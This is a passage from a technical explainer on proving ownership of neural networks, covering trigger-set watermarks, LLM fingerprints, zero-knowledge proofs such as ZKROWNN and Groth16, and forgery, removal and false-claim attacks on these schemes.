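Whoever runs Verify sees the entire marking key, so the owner needs a judge who can keep it secret. Adi and colleagues describe two methods for less trusted verifiers. The simpler one embeds several trigger sets in the model and uses up one per proof, so the number of proofs depends on how many triggers the model can hold.

For language models, that number has turned out to be large. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) embedded 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Earlier schemes either used strings of random tokens as questions, which a thief can easily filter out, or began to damage the model after a few hundred pairs. The damage came partly from pairing sensible questions with random answers, which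 the model had to change a great deal to learn.

Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unusual but plausible. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick the answer at random from the next three. A model can learn such answers more easily, but each one is weaker evidence because another model could match it with a probability of up to one in three.

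Their false-positive bound is the Hoeffding bound above, with 1/3 in place of $1/L$. At the same strict standard of $2^{-128}$ and a tolerance of 10%, each proof needs 139 triggers, so the model holds enough for 176 proofs. Fine-tuning greatly reduces the number of possible proofs. When Nasery and colleagues embedded 8,192 pairs and then trained the model on other data, just over 60% of the pairs survived. An owner who must tolerate 40% errors needs 624 triggers per proof, so 8,192 pairs allow only 13 proofs. A court would probably accept a much weaker standard than $2^{-128}$, which would allow more proofs.

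The owner still cannot use a trigger twice. Nasery and colleagues advise owners to assume that each trigger becomes public after a single test, because the host of the suspect model can then filter it out.

### Why a plain zero-knowledge proof is not enough

Running all of Verify inside a zero-knowledge proof would allow an unlimited number of proofs. This works for the second and third checks, which are calculations. It does not work for the first check, that the trigger labels are wrong, because nobody has an exact formula for what a picture shows. A person could confirm this by looking at the triggers, but would then know them.

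Adi and colleagues address this problem with a technique called *cut-and-choose*. The owner prepares more triggers than needed and commits to all of them. The verifier then chooses some at random for the owner to open. If all the opened triggers have wrong labels, the verifier can be fairly sure that most of the others do too.

The protocol uses $4n$ triggers, or 512 when $n = 128$. The verifier flips a coin for each trigger, and the owner opens those whose coins land heads, about 256 of them. Each correctly labelled photograph has a one-half chance of staying closed, so $k$ of them all stay closed with probability $2^{-k}$. A cheating owner therefore has practically no chance of including more than 128 such photographs undetected, so at least about half of the unopened triggers must have wrong labels.

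The owner embeds only the unopened triggers in the model, because the opened ones are public from the start and a thief could remove them by further training. The opened ones serve only as evidence that the rest are valid. Adi and colleagues note that the pictures and labels are random and independent, so the opened ones reveal nothing about any particular secret picture. But a thief who has seen 256 abstract pictures can guess that the others are abstract too, and could program a service to treat such inputs differently.

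### Retrying the hash in private

To avoid repeating this test with every new verifier, the owner can use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which takes the coin flips from a hash of the verification key. The owner publishes the commitments and the opened half together.

As with any use of the transform, a dishonest owner can then retry in private. Suppose the owner slips twenty correctly labelled photographs into the list. With a live verifier, all twenty stay closed with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and a failed attempt exposes the owner. With a hash, the owner can generate a key, compute the coin flips and, if they would open any of the twenty, draw a new random string for one of the commitments. This changes the verification key, so the hash gives new coin flips.

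The cheat needs about a million attempts on average, which a home computer can make in less than a minute. The cheat then publishes only the key that worked. Timestamps don't prevent this, because all the attempts happen before publication.

The cheat gains more when the list is shorter. With 512 triggers, 20 correct labels make up less than a tenth of the unopened ones and hardly affect the result. A protocol with $n = 20$ would have only 80 triggers, and about 50 would stay unopened, 20 of them with correct labels. With a tolerance of 10%, an innocent ten-class model would still have to match at least 25 of the other 30 labels by luck, so the claim would almost certainly fail. But two fifths of the evidence would be worthless, and the verifier could not tell.

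Each additional correct label doubles the expected work, so hiding 128 of them is infeasible. Verifiers could also require the coin flips to come from a source the owner cannot control or repeat, such as a lottery draw held after the owner publishes the commitments.

### The full protocol

Adi and colleagues call the complete procedure PVerify. It has four steps:

1. The verifier hashes the commitments and checks that the owner opened the triggers that the hash selects.
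2. The verifier checks that the opened triggers and labels match their commitments, and looks at the pictures to confirm that the labels are wrong.
3. Both parties turn the suspect model into a circuit. Its secret input is the unopened part of the marking key, and it outputs 1 if this input matches the commitments and the model gives the committed label for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers.
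4. The owner proves in zero knowledge that they know an input for which the circuit outputs 1.

The unopened triggers stay secret, so the owner can reuse the keys with somebody else. Only the cut-and-choose part is non-interactive, and the owner has to take part in every verification because the last step is a live exchange.

The final result is slightly weaker than that of Verify, because some of the unopened triggers might have correct labels. With about 256 unopened triggers and a tolerance of 10%, the model may miss up to 25. In the worst case, only 128 of the triggers have wrong labels and all 25 misses fall among them. The model still gives the assigned wrong label for at least 103 of those 128, or about 80%, which a ten-class model without the watermark would practically never do. Adi and colleagues note that a longer list brings the effective tolerance back towards $\varepsilon$.

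A more serious restriction is that both parties need the suspect model's weights to build the circuit. PVerify therefore lacks black-box checking, one of the attractions of trigger sets. If a rival runs a stolen copy behind an online service, the owner cannot use the protocol unless the rival hands over the weights. PVerify is better suited to models that anyone can download.

The circuit would also be enormous. ResNet-18, the 18-layer image classifier that Adi and colleagues used in their experiments, performs more than a billion multiplications to classify one ImageNet picture, and the circuit would have to classify about 256 pictures. Adi and colleagues left open the problem of constructing a zero-knowledge proof efficient enough for practical use. *ZKROWNN* (2023) later presented a working system, but for a different kind of watermark.

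### What the 2018 experiments found

The experiments tested the watermark but not the proof of ownership. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images to use as triggers and gave each a random label. Some models learned the triggers from the start of training, with two added to each batch of 100 ordinary images. Others learned them in extra training at the end. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 1,000 categories.

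| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked afterwards | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked afterwards | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
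| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

The mark had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. To test whether it would last, Adi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models, or trained them further, as a thief might. They assumed the thief had as many training examples and as much training time as the owner. In two of the four tests, they also reset the last layer to random values before the extra training.

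Models marked from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four tests. The mark was weaker in models marked only after training, and on CIFAR-100 their trigger accuracy fell steeply when the thief reset the last layer and retrained the whole network.

A thief who adds a second mark to a stolen model is in the same position. Adi and colleagues embedded a new set of 100 triggers in a model that already had one and then fine-tuned it. The original triggers survived, while accuracy on the new ones dropped sharply. If two parties each show a mark in the same model, a court could order a copy to be fine-tuned and see which mark lasts longer.

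The mark weakened more when Adi and colleagues retrained the model for a different task. After retraining on STL-10, another set of photographs, the CIFAR-10 model still gave 72% of the odd answers and the CIFAR-100 model 62%. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 gave only 24%. They had to put the original output layer back to measure this, since the new one may not have the same labels. An owner could not do that with a model behind an online service.

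A score of 72 out of 100 fails Verify if the tolerance is 10%, although the chance that an innocent ten-class model would score that high is below $2^{-110}$. The same score would have passed if the owner had set the tolerance at 30% in advance.

### How well trigger sets have lasted

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) later compared the 2018 embedding method with four newer ones on CIFAR-10, using 200 triggers of various kinds. The 2018 method started with 100% trigger accuracy in every configuration. After fine-tuning on new images from the same collection, trigger accuracy fell for all five methods, and none was consistently better than the others.

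The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may explain part of the difference from the 2018 results. Adi and colleagues had lowered the rate twice during the original training, and they fine-tuned at the final rate. Ngo and colleagues tried three rates, the highest ten times the lowest. They also used a different training algorithm and other kinds of triggers, so the results are not directly comparable.

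In most cases the marks lasted longer when every trigger had the same label, such as "airplane", probably because the network needs less capacity to learn a single odd answer. But using the same label weakens the owner's evidence, because the calculation of 70 triggers assumes independent random labels. If every label is "airplane", an independently trained model that classifies noisy pictures as airplanes will match the entire set.

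Ngo and colleagues also found a way to restore a damaged watermark. The owner, or an impartial party, retrains the suspect model on the original training data without showing it any triggers. In some cases this brought trigger accuracy back to as much as 100%, most reliably when the triggers were pictures unrelated to the model's task. They suggest that mild fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, and that retraining on the original data moves them back to where they also fit the triggers. An unmarked model should show no such recovery. However, the owner needs permission to retrain the suspect model, which a thief has little reason to grant.

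Retraining did not help against *extraction*, in which a thief trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. With the 2018 method, the copies reproduced between 0% and 19.5% of the odd answers on ResNet-18, depending on the kind of trigger. With a method designed to resist extraction, the copies reproduced 65% or more for three of the four kinds, but that method's models were about five percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

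*Neural Dehydration* (2023) reports a method that erased all ten mainstream trigger-based marks it was tested on, with little or no training data. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such attacks succeed. A network that has learned to respond to one trigger usually responds to similar ones as well, so a thief can search the model for an approximate trigger, without opening a commitment, and train the response away. These results are strong evidence against the assumption that removing the mark is as hard as training a new model.

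Qiu and colleagues' remedy is to also train the model on pictures with a slightly altered trigger. These keep their true label, while pictures with the exact trigger get the odd one, so the model learns to respond only to the original trigger. They report that the resulting marks withstood six leading removal attacks. They did not test extraction, which they consider too expensive for most thieves.

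Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) are also more optimistic. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, they study a thief who deletes the neurons that seem to carry the mark but does not know the trigger, and conclude that a well-designed mark can survive this with negligible loss of accuracy. Their main formula gives only an upper limit on the trigger accuracy left after the attack, so it cannot guarantee that any is left. The evidence for survival therefore comes from their experiments, which used one small classifier and a simple square patch as the trigger.

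For language models, *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) offers a different way to stop owners from choosing convenient answers. The method selects each question's answer from a list of 256 by hashing that question together with all the others. If the owner changes one question, the answers to all of them change. Nobody has to judge whether the answers are wrong, since the owner did not pick them.

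*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) retested the scheme with ten questions on three small models. The marked models gave 70% to 90% of the expected answers, and the unmarked ones gave none. Two matches out of ten are enough for a claim. If an unmarked model's answers were spread evenly over the list of possible answers, it would reach two matches by chance about once in 1,500 tests. The real rate is probably higher, because some answers on the list, such as "Sure", are much more common than others. A claimant who already had access to a model could try a few thousand sets of questions in private until one fitted, so this scheme also depends on a reliable date for the commitment.

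In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent schemes, including Chain & Hash, against a host determined to avoid detection. They found that such a host could evade all ten while keeping the model useful.

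## ZKROWNN: a short proof that a network contains a hidden mark

*ZKROWNN* avoids having to judge labels by using a different mark, a string of bits hidden in a network's intermediate values. Reading the bits back takes only arithmetic. The owner makes the proof once, and anyone with the verification key can check it in milliseconds.

### A mark in a layer's average activations

The watermark itself comes from Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers called activations. The owner runs some training images of one class, such as cats, through the network and averages the activations of one layer. A secret matrix $A$ then turns this average $\mu$ into bits, one for each column:

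$$\hat b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma\Big(\sum_i \mu_i A_{ij}\Big) > 0.5, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. A bit is therefore 1 exactly when the sum is positive.

Suppose the layer has three activations with averages $(2, 1, 3)$, and the matrix has the columns $(1, -1, 1)$, $(-1, 2, -1)$, $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$ and $(-2, -1, 2)$. The four sums are 4, −3, 0.5 and 1, so the owner reads 1011. An unrelated network with averages $(3, 3, 1)$ gives 1110, which differs in two of the four bits, the number expected by chance.

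To embed a mark, the owner picks random bits, fills the matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, and trains the network with an extra penalty for each sum that has the wrong sign. Another penalty pulls the activations of each class into a tight cluster, which makes their average more stable. Large networks have many equally good solutions, so this has little effect on accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network was 92.02% accurate with a 128-bit mark and 91.42% accurate without one.

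Rouhani and colleagues found no bit errors after fine-tuning or after an attacker embedded a second mark, but one of the fine-tuned networks had fallen to about 60% accuracy, which left it with little value to a thief. A later attack changes the network's structure without affecting its accuracy. In tests reported in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026), this attack reduced the match with a DeepSigns mark to between 38% and 56%, about what chance would give. A recovery procedure then restored the match to 100%.

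### Turning the extraction into a circuit

To keep the trigger images and the matrix secret, *ZKROWNN* proves the result of the extraction with an arithmetic circuit that performs six steps:

1. Run the trigger images through the suspect model as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the activations.
3. Multiply the average by the matrix.
4. Apply an approximate sigmoid to each sum.
5. Turn each result into a 0 or a 1, with a threshold of 0.5.
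6. Compare the bits with the owner's mark, and output 1 if the share of errors is within a set limit.

The suspect model and the error limit are public. The trigger images, the matrix, the mark and the choice of layer are private.

The circuit is a set of constraints, each requiring the product of two sums to equal a third sum. The prover supplies the intermediate values, and the proof shows that they satisfy every constraint. Fractions do not fit this format, so the prover first multiplies them by a large factor and rounds.

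Comparisons require many constraints because the circuit can only add and multiply. To show that a number is positive, the prover typically has to supply its binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1. The common ReLU step, which replaces negative activations with zero, takes 69 constraints per number.

The sigmoid contains an exponential, which the circuit cannot compute directly, so a polynomial takes its place:

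$$0.5 + 0.2159x - 0.0082x^3 + 0.00018x^5 - \dots$$

With all its terms, the polynomial is above 0.5 for every positive $x$ and below 0.5 for every negative $x$, so the approximation never changes an extracted bit. The circuit could have left out the sigmoid and checked the sign of each sum instead. In a separate benchmark, the sigmoid took about 3,550 constraints per number, which would be roughly 114,000 for a 32-bit mark.

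### Groth16 and its trusted setup

A *succinct* proof is much shorter than the computation it covers and much quicker to check. A non-interactive proof of this kind is usually called a zk-SNARK ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"). ZKROWNN uses Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK that combines all the constraints into one equation between polynomials.

Take a circuit with two constraints, $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $6 \times 4 = 24$. The prover finds polynomials that give the numbers of the first constraint at $x = 1$ and those of the second at $x = 2$. For the left factors this is $L(x) = 4x - 2$, for the right factors $R(x) = x + 2$, and for the products $P(x) = 18x - 12$. Then

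$$L(x)R(x) - P(x) = 4(x-1)(x-2).$$

The right-hand side is zero at 1 and 2 because both constraints hold. If the prover had claimed that $6 \times 4 = 25$, the difference would not be a multiple of $(x-1)(x-2)$.

Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so the verifier can test the equation at a single random point. At $x = 5$, the left side is $18 \times 7 - 78 = 48$ and the right side is $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$. The same test works for a circuit with millions of constraints, which is why the proof can be short.

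The prover must not know the point in advance. With the false product 25, the difference at $x = 5$ is 44, and a cheating prover who knows the test will use that point can replace the factor 4 with $44/12$ and pass. Groth16 therefore needs a *trusted setup*. Someone picks the point and some other random numbers, publishes encoded values that let the prover and verifier calculate with them, and destroys the originals. Anyone who keeps a copy of the originals can forge proofs of false statements.

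According to *ZKROWNN*, either a trusted third party or the verifier runs the setup. A judge who runs it can trust the result, but other people must then trust the judge, which weakens the claim that the proof convinces everyone. The setup also works for only one circuit, so the parties may need to repeat it if a thief adds neurons or layers.

### The measurements from 2023

*ZKROWNN* tested 32-bit marks in the first hidden layer of two small image classifiers, one for MNIST handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The tests ran on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

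| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 2.09 million | 0.59 million |
| Setup | 68 s | 32 s |
| Proving time | 45 s | 11 s |
| Proof size | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Verification key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Verification time | 29 ms | 1 ms |

The verification key is large for MNIST because it grows with the number of public values. That network's first layer has 784 × 512 = 401,408 weights, and the key takes up just under 40 bytes for each. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 864 weights, which at the same rate gives the 35 KB size of its key. So the proof used only the first layer, and anyone holding the key can work out which layer carries the mark, which is meant to be private.

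*ZKROWNN* acknowledges that a mark in a deeper layer would require more computation. Rouhani and colleagues had used the second-to-last layer, with 1% of the training data as triggers, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network takes about 236,000 constraints per image, so a circuit with 590,000 constraints can handle only two or three images. At the same speed, 500 images would take about 37 minutes.

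The MNIST circuit did not fit in memory, so the prover calculated a small part of the first layer beforehand and entered the results as private inputs. *ZKROWNN* explains that this leaks nothing, but does not describe any check that the results are correct. Without such a check, a dishonest prover could enter whatever numbers produced the desired bits.

### Proofs for large models

In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the overhead of such cryptography a significant barrier to its use. That overhead has since fallen quickly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that a 32-billion-parameter language model had processed 4,096 tokens correctly. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed up to fifteen minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

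Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them per token, at 111 tokens per second. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model.

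Most of the computation in extracting a watermark is running the network, so these results make proofs for marks in large language models feasible. The systems would still need some changes. An ownership proof has public weights and secret triggers, whereas FlashProve hides the weights from a customer who already knows the prompt. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the triggers.

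The newer proofs are also much larger. One Sable proof is 134.8 MiB, about a million times the size of a Groth16 proof, although it needs no trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to produce constant-size proofs without a trusted setup and applies it to a version of the language model DeepSeek.

### Making up a key for somebody else's model

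*ZKROWNN* assumes a *semi-honest* prover, who follows the protocol. This is a strange assumption for an ownership dispute, where the verifier's main worry is a claimant who cheats. Groth16 prevents the claimant from lying about the arithmetic, but a cheating claimant doesn't need to. The circuit only checks that *some* combination of triggers, matrix and mark fits the model, and such a combination exists for every model.

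The easiest way to cheat is to take any images and any random matrix, run the extraction on somebody else's network, and declare the resulting bits to be the mark. The error rate is then zero, so the proof is valid, and the verifier cannot object to the mark because it is a private input.

If the verifier requires a particular mark, such as a code for the claimant's name, the cheat can adjust the matrix to produce it. In the four-bit example, the mark extracted from the network is 1011. To get 0001 instead, the cheat reverses every sign in the first and third columns of the matrix, which changes their sums from 4 and 0.5 to −4 and −0.5. The network's weights stay the same. This method can produce any string of any length from any network, as long as none of the sums is exactly zero.

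Looking at the matrix would not expose the forgery. A normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so a column with its signs flipped is just as likely as the original. If the target bits are random, the forged matrix has exactly the same distribution as an honest one. Training tends to push a real mark's sums away from zero, so the forged mark's sums might look suspicious, but the proof shows only that the bits match. A careful cheat could also draw extra columns and keep those with sums far from zero.

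Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, had demonstrated a similar forgery on an older watermark by Uchida and colleagues, whose bits are read from the weights in the same way. They kept the network fixed and used optimisation to find a matrix for a made-up 256-bit mark. This took 50 seconds, and the forged matrix was hard to tell from the real one. Every bit of the false mark survived fine-tuning. They also argued that such forgeries are always possible when the network's accuracy does not depend on the key.

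Their remedy was a network that works well only with the right key, called a passport. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) later forged passports by adding layers to the network, and reported that the attack also worked on DeepSigns with little loss of accuracy.

### Fixing the key beforehand

The owner can prevent this kind of forgery by publishing a dated commitment to the triggers, the matrix and the mark before releasing the model. The circuit must then also check that the private inputs match the commitment. *MeMark* (2026), which marks networks whose neurons communicate in spikes, finds that a claimant can get a valid response from a published model without embedding anything, so it also requires a key committed earlier.

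If the claimant drew the matrix at random before the model existed, each bit has an even chance of matching, and the probability that all 32 match is one in 4.3 billion. An error limit of 10% allows up to three wrong bits, which raises the probability to about one in 780,000. Someone who published a million commitments would then have a good chance of a match with any given model. A longer mark would prevent this. Rouhani and colleagues fitted 64 bits into their MNIST network and 128 into their CIFAR-10 networks.

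*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) makes forgery harder in another way, by calculating the mark as a hash of the secret key. Cheats who change the key to fit the mark also change the mark, so they have to keep trying keys until the two match. This takes about four billion attempts for a 32-bit mark, which is feasible, but a 256-bit mark would take far too many. *PP-Mark* uses hashing similarly for images. If the proof relied only on the public score, a dishonest producer could make up a pattern that fits an unmarked picture, so the proof also has to show that the pattern came from a secret key and the details of the image's generation.

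The matrix has to be random as well as old. Activations are never negative after a ReLU step, so a column of positive numbers gives a 1 on almost any network, and a column of negative numbers gives a 0. A cheater could commit to such a matrix years in advance and later claim every model with a suitable layer. To prevent this, the rules could require the owner to generate the matrix from a public random value. The verifier could also ask the owner to prove that the same key fails on several unrelated models.

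### A committed extractor for Stable Signature

In *Provable Watermark Extraction*, a poster at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, Bagad, Domb and colleagues built a commitment into their proof from the start. They worked with Stable Signature, Meta's watermark for images from diffusion models. A neural network called the extractor reads the mark from an image, and Meta has to keep the extractor private to prevent attacks.

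Here the picture is public and the network is secret, the reverse of ZKROWNN. Without a commitment, a claimant could train an extractor to find their mark in a particular photograph. Bagad and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment to the extractor's weights together with the watermarking system. Each proof then shows that the committed extractor gives the claimed result for the picture.

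The extractor has nine convolutional layers, followed by an averaging step and a final layer. A proof for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels took 5.4 minutes on a high-end desktop computer, and Bagad and colleagues expected further optimisation to reduce that time considerably.

The commitment does not show that the extractor only detects marks that are present. An owner could commit to a network that outputs their mark for every picture, and the proofs would still pass. A verifier could test for this by choosing some unmarked pictures and asking for proofs of what the extractor outputs for them.

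Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025), from the group behind ZKROWNN, also apply zero-knowledge extraction to marks in programs written by language models. Checking such a mark often reveals the signature, and the owner then has to put a new one in the code before using it again.

### Getting hold of the suspect's weights

ZKROWNN, like the protocol of Adi and colleagues, needs the suspect's weights. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that a thief who runs a copy behind an online service is unlikely to reveal them. Such a service normally returns only answers, so the owner cannot calculate the average activations or prove anything about them.

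A court order for the weights may not be enough, because the thief can hand over a different model from the one the service runs. Systems like FlashProve could help. If a provider has committed to its weights and proves that each response came from them, a court can check whether the weights it receives match the commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial services that keeps the weights hidden.

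The owner knows the triggers and the provider knows the weights, so neither can make the proof alone. If both want to keep this information private, they could use *multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs, but Jandali and colleagues describe the extra computing and communication as a bottleneck for large language models. The provider would also have to cooperate, and one that stole the model has little reason to do so unless customers or regulators demand it.

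## False ownership claims backed by valid commitments

If owners must publish a dated commitment before a dispute, nobody can invent a key to fit a model already on the market. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest claimant can still commit to triggers that will probably match models not yet trained. The estimate that 70 triggers are enough is based on the assumption that an innocent model matches the committed labels only by chance, but Liu and colleagues looked for inputs on which innocent models tend to make the same mistake.

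### Accuser, suspect and judge

In their account of a dispute, an accuser tells a judge that a suspect's model is a copy. The accuser presents triggers, labels and a timestamped commitment, which covers the triggers and labels as well as the accuser's identity and the accuser's own model. The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

1. The accuser's model gives the committed labels.
2. The suspect's model gives them too.
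3. The commitment matches everything the accuser has presented.
4. The commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

A model passes if its share of matching labels exceeds a threshold the judge set in advance. The judge only needs to query the suspect's service, and the suspect need not know about the test.

Most published schemes do not require a timestamp. Liu and colleagues added one to make false claims as hard as possible, although they knew of no existing model that had one. Without a timestamp, an accuser can query the finished model and look for triggers that need to fool only that model, which is much easier.

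### Registration with a judge in DAWN

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) does require timestamps, and it describes the whole procedure before a judge. DAWN protects a classifier behind an online service from thieves who train a copy on its answers. The service returns wrong labels for a small fraction of each client's queries, for example fewer than 0.5%. A keyed hash of the input determines which queries get a wrong label and what that label is. A thief's model learns these errors along with the correct answers, so they work as a trigger set that also identifies the client.

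The owner posts a hash of the model on a public bulletin board. For each client, the owner also posts a hash of the triggers and wrong labels, linked to the hash of the model, and can update this entry as the client sends more queries. To make an accusation, the owner confidentially gives the judge the model, one client's triggers and the address of the suspect's service. The judge then checks that:

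1. the hash of the triggers is on the board;
2. the owner's model has the hash named in that entry;
3. the model's hash went up before the entry;
4. the suspect's service gives enough of the wrong labels;
5. the owner's model itself gives different labels.

The suspect can contest the verdict by handing their own model to the judge. The judge confirms that it answers the triggers the same way the service does and looks up its hash. If the suspect posted that hash before the owner posted theirs, the suspect wins.

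Szyller and colleagues calculate that for a model with 256 labels, 70 triggers are enough even if the suspect's model is allowed to miss 80% of them. The suspect's model then has to match 14, and the chance of this is below $2^{-64}$ if each match has a probability of 1/256. They warn that an accuser with access to both models can beat these odds by collecting inputs on which the two disagree and presenting the suspect's answers as the wrong labels.

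DAWN's rules do not seem to prevent this. The accuser's model has to be older than the suspect's, but the triggers only have to be newer than the accuser's model. An accuser with an old registered model could therefore wait for a rival to release a model and then add suitable triggers. Liu and colleagues prevent this by requiring the triggers to be older than the suspect's model. They also have the judge check that the wrong labels follow from the keyed hash.

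### Mistakes that many models share

A timestamp defeats any forgery that requires access to the suspect's model, such as a projection matrix fitted to a trained network. It also settles disputes with a thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen model, because the thief's commitment will be newer than the owner's.

A valid commitment can still back a false claim based on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person still sees the same thing but a neural network gives a wrong answer. Adversarial examples made with one model often fool others trained for the same task, even if those models differ in structure and training data. An accuser can therefore train a few models, find altered images that fool all of them, and commit to these images with the wrong labels. A model that a competitor later trains for the same task will probably make many of the same mistakes.

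Suppose one of the triggers is a slightly altered photograph of a cat that models tend to label "dog". The scheme of Adi and colleagues requires a wrong label, and anyone can see that "dog" is wrong. The commitment has an early date and opens correctly. The accuser's model also labels the picture "dog", although the accuser never trained it to. Cut-and-choose, in which the owner opens a random half of the triggers, would reveal only recognisable pictures with wrong labels.

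Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not expose the accuser, because it is true that the suspect's model gives the committed labels. The error is concluding from this that the model must be a copy. The proof may even help the accuser, since it hides the unopened pictures from a judge who might have noticed signs of tampering.

### Results for six schemes

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 watermarks and five fingerprints. They use "fingerprint" to mean a distinctive feature that a finished model already has, so the owner does not need to change the model. They argue that all 16 schemes are open to false claims because each relies on a model's response to a trigger set. They left out marks in weights or activations, such as DeepSigns, which they consider too easy to remove.

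They tried the attack on six of the schemes: the watermark of Adi and colleagues, EWE, a scheme by Li and colleagues, DAWN, a fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues, and dataset inference. EWE ties its triggers to ordinary data so that removing them damages the model. The triggers in Li and colleagues' scheme look like ordinary training images. Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint consists of adversarial examples that should fool copies but not independent models. Dataset inference tests whether a model treats the owner's training data differently from other data.

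For CIFAR-10, they split the training images in half, then trained the accuser's model on one half and the suspect's model, which had a different structure, on the other. They did the same with ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories. The third target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, whose structure and training data they did not know. They trained the accuser's model for this target on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. Each claim used 100 triggers.

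Whether a claim succeeds depends on the judge's threshold, which can be set in several ways. An *independent* threshold is the highest score that any independently trained model gets on an honest trigger set. This threshold is low, so it catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. An *extracted* threshold is the lowest score among known copies of a marked model. It is usually much higher, which protects innocent developers but lets a thief escape by slightly damaging the mark. A *mixed* threshold averages the scores of independent models and copies, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible choice in practice.

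Each table cell gives the false claim's score, then the mixed threshold, then the extracted threshold, all in per cent. For dataset inference, the figures are normalised effect sizes instead of shares of matching labels.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 / 29.0 / 48.0 | 72.6 / 23.5 / 32.0 | 68.4 / 42.4 / 59.0 |
| EWE | 69.3 / 32.9 / 64.0 | 87.6 / 37.5 / 63.0 | 68.0 / 2.9 / 2.0 |
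| Li and colleagues | 94.3 / 61.5 / 100 | 72.6 / 65.0 / 100 | 68.4 / 55.5 / 56.0 |
| DAWN | 69.3 / 38.5 / 76.0 | 87.6 / 42.5 / 82.0 | 68.0 / 26.0 / 45.0 |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 / 57.5 / 87.0 | 72.6 / 30.0 / 46.0 | 68.4 / 28.5 / 36.0 |
| Dataset inference | 100 / 81.4 / 72.8 | 100 / 69.6 / 62.6 | 99.9 / 14.1 / 8.2 |

The false claims exceeded the mixed threshold in every case. Liu and colleagues write that they also exceeded the extracted threshold for every scheme except Li and colleagues', but in their own figures the claim against DAWN on CIFAR-10 also fell short, at 69.3% against a threshold of 76.0%. That claim succeeded when the two models shared either their structure or their training data. Li and colleagues' scheme resisted the false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because its copies kept every trigger, so a judge could require a perfect score.

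The Rekognition result is less striking than it looks because guessing at random between the two possible labels would produce a match half the time. However, an accurate service should mislabel far fewer than half of the photographs when their content is still clear to a person.

Dataset inference can wrongly flag an independent model as a copy, even when the accuser is honest, simply because the model's training data resembles the owner's. On CIFAR-10, an independent model could score as high as 90.0, while a copy could score as low as 72.8.

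A stricter judge could require 90% of the labels to match, as in the earlier example with 10% tolerance. Under the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the false claims on ImageNet and Rekognition would then fail, but the one on CIFAR-10 would still pass. This rule would also miss real thefts, since a real copy of the marked CIFAR-10 model matched as few as 48% of the labels.

The attack takes little compute. Making the CIFAR-10 triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training ten extra models to improve the triggers took another three hours. The accuser does not need a very accurate model either. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a suspect's model with 86.3% accuracy.

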